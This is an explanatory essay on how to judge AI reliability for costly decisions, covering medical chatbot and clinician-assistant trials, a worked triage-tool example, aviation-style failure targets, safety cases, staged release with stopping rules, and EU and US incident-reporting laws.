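The drop between the chatbots' suggestions and the participants' answers was even larger, from 69% to about a third. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, which is hardly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Part of the drop is due to the scoring, since a shorter list is less likely to include a relevant condition.

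The contrast between 95% and a third, which has had most of the attention, exaggerates the communication problem for someone who mainly needs to know whether to go to hospital. The models alone answered that question correctly only 56% of the time, so perfect communication would have raised participants' accuracy by about 13 percentage points and still left them wrong nearly half the time.

Two kinds of test that need no human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and the models' scores on them had almost no relation to how participants did. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition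 61% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios.

The participants were paid £2.25 to work from a written description rather than symptoms of their own, so they had less reason to persist than someone in pain, though they were also calmer. The scenarios covered common conditions, and results for rare ones might differ.

The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best. Yet Bean and colleagues say in their public summary that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. The trial supports this for naming conditions with these three models, but not for deciding what to do, where the control group did no better than the chatbot users.

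A repeat with current models would be easy to design and very valuable. Huazhong University of Science and Technology has completed the closest trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a randomised comparison of a language model with ordinary internet searches, but its findings are not yet part of the published debate. Newer models still make some of the same mistakes on their own. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 was the best of three models at answering patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three sometimes underestimated the urgency.

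Better chatbot design may reduce how much information gets lost in conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial that Google offered to 5,960 American adults. It compared two versions of an agent that took people through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment with a chatbot given minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and more of the agents' users felt prepared. But everyone in the trial used AI, so the results can't show whether any of the chatbots was better than none. Participants also gave their ratings straight after the conversation, before they could know whether it had helped them at the appointment.

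### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

A trained clinician should be better than a member of the public at telling an AI what matters and at judging its suggestions. The largest test of this comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow one for advice the clinician can ignore, and a red one that the clinician has to acknowledge.

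*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had given the tool, AI Consult, to about half of its clinicians, in a way equivalent to random assignment. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. That is one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided in every 14.

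These are large effects for a cheap tool, but the doctors on the panel rated clinicians' notes rather than their actions. AI Consult reads the same notes and prompts clinicians to add detail. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked about a patient's allergies but didn't write down the answer would look careless to the panel, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping. This is especially likely for history-taking, where errors fell by 32%.

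The panel's doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They didn't know who had the tool, so their disagreement wouldn't make the tool look better than it was, but it does make the number of errors uncertain.

Going by the published figures, the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. In a follow-up call eight days later, only 4.3% of patients seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. More than 60% of patients didn't answer the call. Most of the errors evidently did no harm that patients noticed within a week, either because the errors were minor or because the patients would have recovered anyway. Patients' own reports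 are also a poor measure of good care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones.

OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, helped analyse and report it, employed several of its authors and selected the doctors on the panel. The paper discloses all this, and blinding limited how much OpenAI's interest could affect the ratings. But a company with such a large stake in the results should not be the only source of evidence, so there was a strong case for a second, more independent trial.

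A hospital that bought the tool might not get the same results. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance, and clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, and the share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from over a third to 20%. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

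### Better notes, similar patients

The second trial began at Penda a few days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and three of the paper's authors were Penda employees.

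Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were an estimated 23% lower with the tool. The margin of error ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the result was not statistically significant.

The tool's group had slightly more failures but lower adjusted odds of failure, probably because the two groups had a different mix of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without it, and another supplied 2% and 13%. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. Adjusting for this is sensible, but the apparent benefit then depends on the adjustment. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures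 that was not statistically significant, without mentioning that the raw share of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

Other reports of the trial had conflicting headlines. NIHR Birmingham BRC (2026) used *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, while Pkhakadze (2026) used *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care*. The first headline has some support, because a panel that reviewed 2,000 visits was considerably more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But the trial found no clear improvement on specific measures such as correct use of antibiotics or the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

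The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, so "no benefit" also overstates the result. About 98% of patients in each group recovered without a treatment failure, which left few failures to prevent. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the true effect could plausibly range from 13 fewer to one more. At four cents a patient, even a small reduction would be good value if it is real.

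The trial found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that it was too small to detect rare harms. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% to some degree unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the clinicians' response was unjustified 72% of the time. Much of the good advice therefore never reached the patient, as in the trial with the British public.

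Clinicians can also follow advice they should reject. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study in which 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with a model's help. The researchers had not told them that some of the model's answers were wrong. The help made the doctors more accurate overall but led some of them to rely on it when they shouldn't have.

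One anecdote about the Penda trial comes from Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, who told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. AI Consult suggested checking his heart because it was beating fast, and Njeri heard a murmur, which turned out to be caused by a heart defect. Without the suggestion, Njeri would have sent him home. The case is good evidence that the tool can catch something a clinician would miss, and a trial that measured treatment failure over 14 days might well not detect such a case. The anecdote doesn't show how often this happens, or how often an alert distracts a clinician from something else.

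### What a hospital would have concluded

A hospital that had seen only one of these pieces of evidence could have reached almost any decision.

| Evidence | Main result | Likely conclusion from this alone |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing questions | Leading models score around 90% | Let the chatbot advise patients |
| Bromide case | One man was poisoned after using ChatGPT | Keep patients away from chatbots |
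| Bean and colleagues' trial | Chatbot users did no better than the control group | Don't offer patients these chatbots |
| Korom and colleagues' study | Clinicians' notes contained fewer errors | Buy the assistant for clinicians |
| Agweyu and colleagues' trial | Notes improved, but treatment failures didn't clearly fall | Keep testing the assistant |

The last conclusion is the best supported, because that trial measured what happened to patients and compared it with ordinary care. But it applies only to clinicians using an assistant. The British trial is much more relevant to decisions about a chatbot that patients use by themselves, even though its participants were only pretending to be ill.

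The exam score did not predict the result of either trial because an exam doesn't test how people use the model. In the British trial, users had to decide which symptoms to mention and which suggestions to believe. In Kenya, clinicians had to decide whether to act on an alert, and most patients were going to recover anyway. A perfect exam score would not have removed these obstacles.

The poisoning case failed to predict the average result for a different reason. It became known only because it ended so badly. Someone who generalised from it would have expected chatbot users to make more dangerous choices than the control group, but the two groups chose the right course of action about equally often. The trials were far too small to rule out another such case.

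The British and Kenyan trials both used GPT-4o, though the versions and tasks were not identical. Most of the difference in results probably came from who used the model and what they did with its answers.

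## Evidence for deployment decisions where errors are costly

The Kenyan and British trials tested two uses of AI in medicine, and neither provides much evidence about a third, such as deciding which patients in an emergency department can wait. A hospital that wants software for that job needs evidence of how well the software does it. The same applies to a court that wants an AI to check citations, or a firm that wants one to approve refunds.

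Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions it covers, and evidence. The definition has to cover more than the model. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician has done the wrong thing even though no single part seems to have failed.

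A decision also requires a comparison with whatever happens now. Before relying on a system, people should find out:

- *The exact task and the people it covers.* Checking that a cited case exists is a different task from checking that it supports the argument, and adults with chest pain are different patients from toddlers with a fever.
- *The current alternative*, measured in the same way. It may be a good doctor, an exhausted one or a four-hour queue.
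- *The error rate and its margin of error*, with misses and false alarms counted separately.
- *How serious the errors are, and whether anyone would notice in time.* A clerk can look up an invented citation in a minute. A patient sent home with a heart attack may not come back.
- *Whether the same error can hit many users at once.* A careless clerk affects one office, but a bad update affects every office that uses the software.
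- *What people do with the output.* Good advice helps nobody if staff ignore it, as the clinicians in Kenya often did.

### A triage tool with fewer misses and more deaths

Suppose 10,000 people with emergencies come to a group of hospitals. Clinicians wrongly decide that 300 of them can wait, and one in ten of those misses is fatal. A new tool would miss 200, but one in five of those would be fatal. The hospitals could also have a nurse recheck everyone the tool classifies as non-urgent, which would catch half of its misses.

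| | Misses | Share of misses that are fatal | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Tool alone | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Tool with a nurse's check | 100 | 20% | 20 |

If the hospitals went by the error rate, they would buy the tool, and ten more people would die. Perhaps the clinicians' mistakes are mostly in borderline cases, while the tool sometimes misses a stroke because the patient described it oddly. Risk is the failure rate multiplied by the severity of the failures, as in Rabanser and colleagues' safety score. If severity is the chance that an error is fatal, the risk is 3% × 10% = 0.3% for the clinicians and 2% × 20% = 0.4% for the tool. The nurse's check halves the tool's risk to 0.2% without any change to the tool.

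That last figure assumes that the nurse catches fatal misses as often as the others. Of the tool's 200 misses, 40 are fatal. A nurse who caught 95 of the 160 non-fatal misses and five of the fatal ones would also have caught half of the total, but 35 people would die. To beat the clinicians, the check has to catch more than a quarter of the fatal misses, so a test of the check should count those separately.

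The comparison is also unfair to the clinicians, because nobody checks their work. If a nurse caught half of their misses too, deaths would fall to 15, fewer than with the tool. The hospitals might then do better to hire the nurse and skip the tool, unless it frees up enough of the clinicians' time to save lives elsewhere.

The table also leaves out false alarms. A tool that marked every patient urgent would miss no emergencies. If the 10,000 emergencies arrive among 100,000 patients, each extra percentage point of false alarms puts another 900 non-emergency patients in the urgent queue, where they delay care for the real emergencies.

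Even a large trial might not settle which option is safer. Suppose the first two rows came from a trial with 10,000 emergencies in each group. The hospitals could be confident that the tool missed fewer emergencies and that its misses were deadlier. But they couldn't be confident that it caused more deaths, because a gap of ten or more deaths would arise by chance over a quarter of the time even if the two options were equally safe. A trial would need about 55,000 emergencies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30 and 40 deaths per 10,000. Experts could instead grade the severity of every miss, which would give researchers more to count than deaths alone, though the doctors who rated visits in Kenya often disagreed with one another.

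Finally, the clinicians' 300 misses come from many people who tend to miss different things, while the tool's 200 might all be of one kind. One advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can remove them everywhere.

### Failure targets set by consequence

Aviation regulators set stricter limits on failures with worse consequences. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A failure that only adds significantly to the crew's workload may happen about once in 100,000 hours.

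The figure of one in a billion comes from accident records and a rough assumption. Aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in their systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators took that rate, one accident per 10 million hours, as the limit for all the systems together. They assumed that the systems could cause a catastrophe in about 100 ways and gave each a hundredth of the total, or one per billion hours.

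Nobody could demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours by flying. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for more than 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion.

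Industrial plants use a similar scale for automatic protection such as emergency shutdown valves. The worse the accident a valve is meant to prevent, the higher the *safety integrity level* it needs.

| Safety integrity level | Must fail less often than | Trials without a failure to show this by testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 times it is needed | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
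| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Rabanser and colleagues give 1 in 100,000 for level 4, which is the strict end of its range.

The triage tool misses one emergency in 50, so it would only reach level 1 by this standard, and the clinicians, who miss one in 33, would do no better. An airline can keep an aircraft on the ground until it meets the target, but an emergency department has to sort patients as they arrive, using the best method it has. Fixed targets therefore make most sense where people can do without the system, and comparisons with current practice make most sense where they can't.

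Setting error limits by consequence works just as well for AI. Before testing, a firm could decide that its refund agent may choose the wrong reason code in at most 1 in 100 cases but may pay out a large sum without approval in at most 1 in 100,000.

Multiplying failure rates works much less well for two copies of a model, because their errors are not independent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Suppose the triage tool and a second checker each miss one emergency in 50. If their errors were independent, both would miss only one in 2,500. If the second checker runs on the same model and misses half of the emergencies the tool misses, both will miss one in 100. A nurse who sees the tool's result before examining the patient isn't fully independent either.

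Open-ended inputs are another difficulty. Engineers can list the temperatures and vibrations an aircraft sensor must withstand, but nobody can list everything a frightened patient might type. A hospital can narrow the task, for example by using the tool only for adults with a few common complaints and sending everyone else to a clinician. Pan and colleagues would also count a referral to a person as a success when the system detects that it lacks support for an answer. Both measures make the tool less useful, and too many referrals would leave clinicians with as much work as before.

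Models also change much faster than aircraft. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to the model, its instructions or the software around it, and retesting whatever the change affects. If a hospital needed 3,000 error-free trials for each version and the vendor released a new version every month, the hospital would need 36,000 trials a year. It could instead insist on a fixed version and a say in when to replace it, but it would get improvements later.

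### Safety cases

Engineers combine such evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 and that they have since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

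A safety case for the triage tool might begin with the claim that using it with a nurse's check, in this hospital, leads to no more deaths than triage does now. Smaller claims would support this one, for example that the nurse catches more than a quarter of the fatal misses and that someone would soon notice if this changed. Each claim needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. A vendor could submit a 95% exam score, but would then have to explain why the exam questions resemble the cases this hospital sees.

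Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for advanced AI sometimes don't explain how the evidence supports the claim. One claimed that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks and gave evidence, but no argument. They also object that AI safety cases usually concern the decision to release a finished model, and treat the model as safe because its developer found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design, and that tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step. They want safety cases to begin with development and continue until a system is retired.

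A safety case shouldn't end at release. Good design decisions are weaker evidence of safety for AI than for aircraft. An engineer can calculate how much load a thicker wing spar will bear, but nobody can yet calculate how a change in training will affect a model's rare errors, so a safety case for AI has to rely more on tests and monitoring.

A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms what everybody already believed. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case treated it as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after 30 years of successful flight.

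The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for AI on similar grounds, arguing that they are bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risks. Good ones do, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case were also told to do this. A hospital could reduce the danger by paying someone outside the project to look for flaws in the argument.

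### Staged release and stopping rules

Early in the decision, benchmarks are a cheap way to cut twenty products down to three, since a tool that does badly on written medical questions is not worth a trial. Anecdotes can then help testers choose what to test. If another hospital reports that a tool overlooked a stroke in a patient who complained only of clumsiness, testers can write a hundred versions of that complaint and count the errors. Pan and colleagues likewise use incident stories to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

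The hospital then has to estimate the rates itself, and it can limit the harm by releasing the tool in stages. In the first stage, the tool assesses every arrival but nobody sees the result. This puts no patient at risk and shows how many emergencies the tool would have missed among those that clinicians recognised. The hospital will find emergencies that both missed only if someone follows up the patients who went home. A silent test also can't show how staff will react to the tool's advice.

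In the second stage, clinicians see the advice but still make the decision. Pan and colleagues recommend restricting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and blocking irreversible actions until field use has shown that the safeguards work. The tool would sort patients itself only in a third stage, perhaps at one hospital on randomly chosen days and with the nurse's check in place.

The hospital needs to write a stopping rule before each stage, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason why each death was exceptional. At the clinicians' rate, misses in 500 emergencies would cause 1.5 deaths on average. Suppose the hospital will suspend the tool if there are five such deaths.

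| True death rate with the tool | Chance of five or more deaths in 500 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Same as the clinicians' | 2% |
| Twice as high | 18% |
| Five times as high | 87% |

The rule would probably stop a disastrous tool early and would seldom stop a safe one, but it would usually let through a tool that doubled the number of deaths. Detecting a doubling would take more cases, so counting should continue after a tool passes the first stage. Some errors should also lead to a pause without any calculation, for example if the tool twice sends home a patient with obvious signs of a stroke.

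Monitoring after release can reveal failures that were too rare to appear in the trials or that began with an update. It must also measure failures relative to use, such as per mile driven. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 occasions from December 2017 to November 2019 when test cars in California left self-driving mode. The rate per mile fell by about 7% a month for Cruise and 14% a month for Pony AI. Waymo had the lowest rate of the four companies, but its decline of 2% a month could have been due to chance. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo's figures justified further monitoring but not a report of progress.

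A count can also fall for a bad reason. A car that keeps driving when it should hand over control will leave self-driving mode less often. Similarly, if nurses overrule the triage tool less often each month, the tool may have improved or the nurses may have stopped looking closely. The hospital could find out which by having a doctor re-examine a random sample of the patients whom the tool and the nurse both considered non-urgent.

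### The cost of waiting

Demanding strong evidence can lead to avoidable deaths. Suppose the tool with the nurse's check would reduce deaths from 30 to 20 per 10,000 emergencies. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 39,000 emergencies in each group, and about 39 people in the group without the tool would die because they didn't have it. People outside the trial would also die for lack of the tool before the result was known. This objection to demanding strong evidence is strongest where the alternative to the tool is worst, as in a clinic where nobody is qualified to do triage.

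But nobody knows in advance whether the tool will save lives. If the hospitals introduced it everywhere and the nurses turned out to be too busy to check, ten more people would die in every 10,000 emergencies, and the hospitals might not find out without a comparison group. If they kept no records, they would have little more than anecdotes even after years of use.

Staged release avoids much of the delay because some patients get the tool while the evidence is still coming in. It also limits the damage. If the tool is as dangerous as in the second row of the table, using it for 500 emergencies will cause, on average, about half a death more than relying on the clinicians would. The hospital can expand use without waiting for certainty, as long as the likely benefit outweighs the likely harm, and it can ask for less evidence when a mistake would be easy to reverse. If the tool is good, some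 people will still die because of the remaining delay.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires closer supervision of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that pose "systemic risk." According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a page with the amended text, a model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators may assess with benchmarks and other tools. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can also designate a model itself.

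This is a sensible way to use benchmarks, since the aim is to identify which models are powerful enough to need more scrutiny. One study for the Commission, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining the results of several benchmarks into a single measure of capability, which would make the classification less dependent on the flaws of any one test. But according to the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 111*), benchmarks should also be "strong predictors" of systemic risk. That standard is much harder to meet, because risk also depends on how people use a model. The classification does not indicate how often a model makes mistakes in a hospital.

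Since August 2025, developers of models with systemic risk have had to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", and enforcement began in August 2026. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed as a result. The newsletter also describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the strictest duties rely on companies' own declarations and want the EU to be able to verify them.

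The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in courts, hiring and emergency triage. The European Commission's *Article 72* will require providers of these systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. This could supply the denominators that registers of failures lack, although the article doesn't require providers to publish the data. The European Commission's *Article 73* will also require them to report serious incidents to national authorities. If a triage tool also counts as a medical device, reports of deaths and injuries come under medical device law instead.

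These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that summer postponed the high-risk rules they depend on. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

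California and New York have passed narrower laws about the most advanced models.

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
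| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describe the two states' deadlines. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

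Both state laws are mainly about catastrophes, which an analysis for the California Legislature describes as harms of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The laws generally don't cover ordinary errors, such as an invented citation or a missed emergency. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a California report has to include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The report can omit how many times people had used the model.

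The public won't see the individual reports, which are exempt from public records requests and go to the legislature and the governor, possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the first is due on 1 January 2027.
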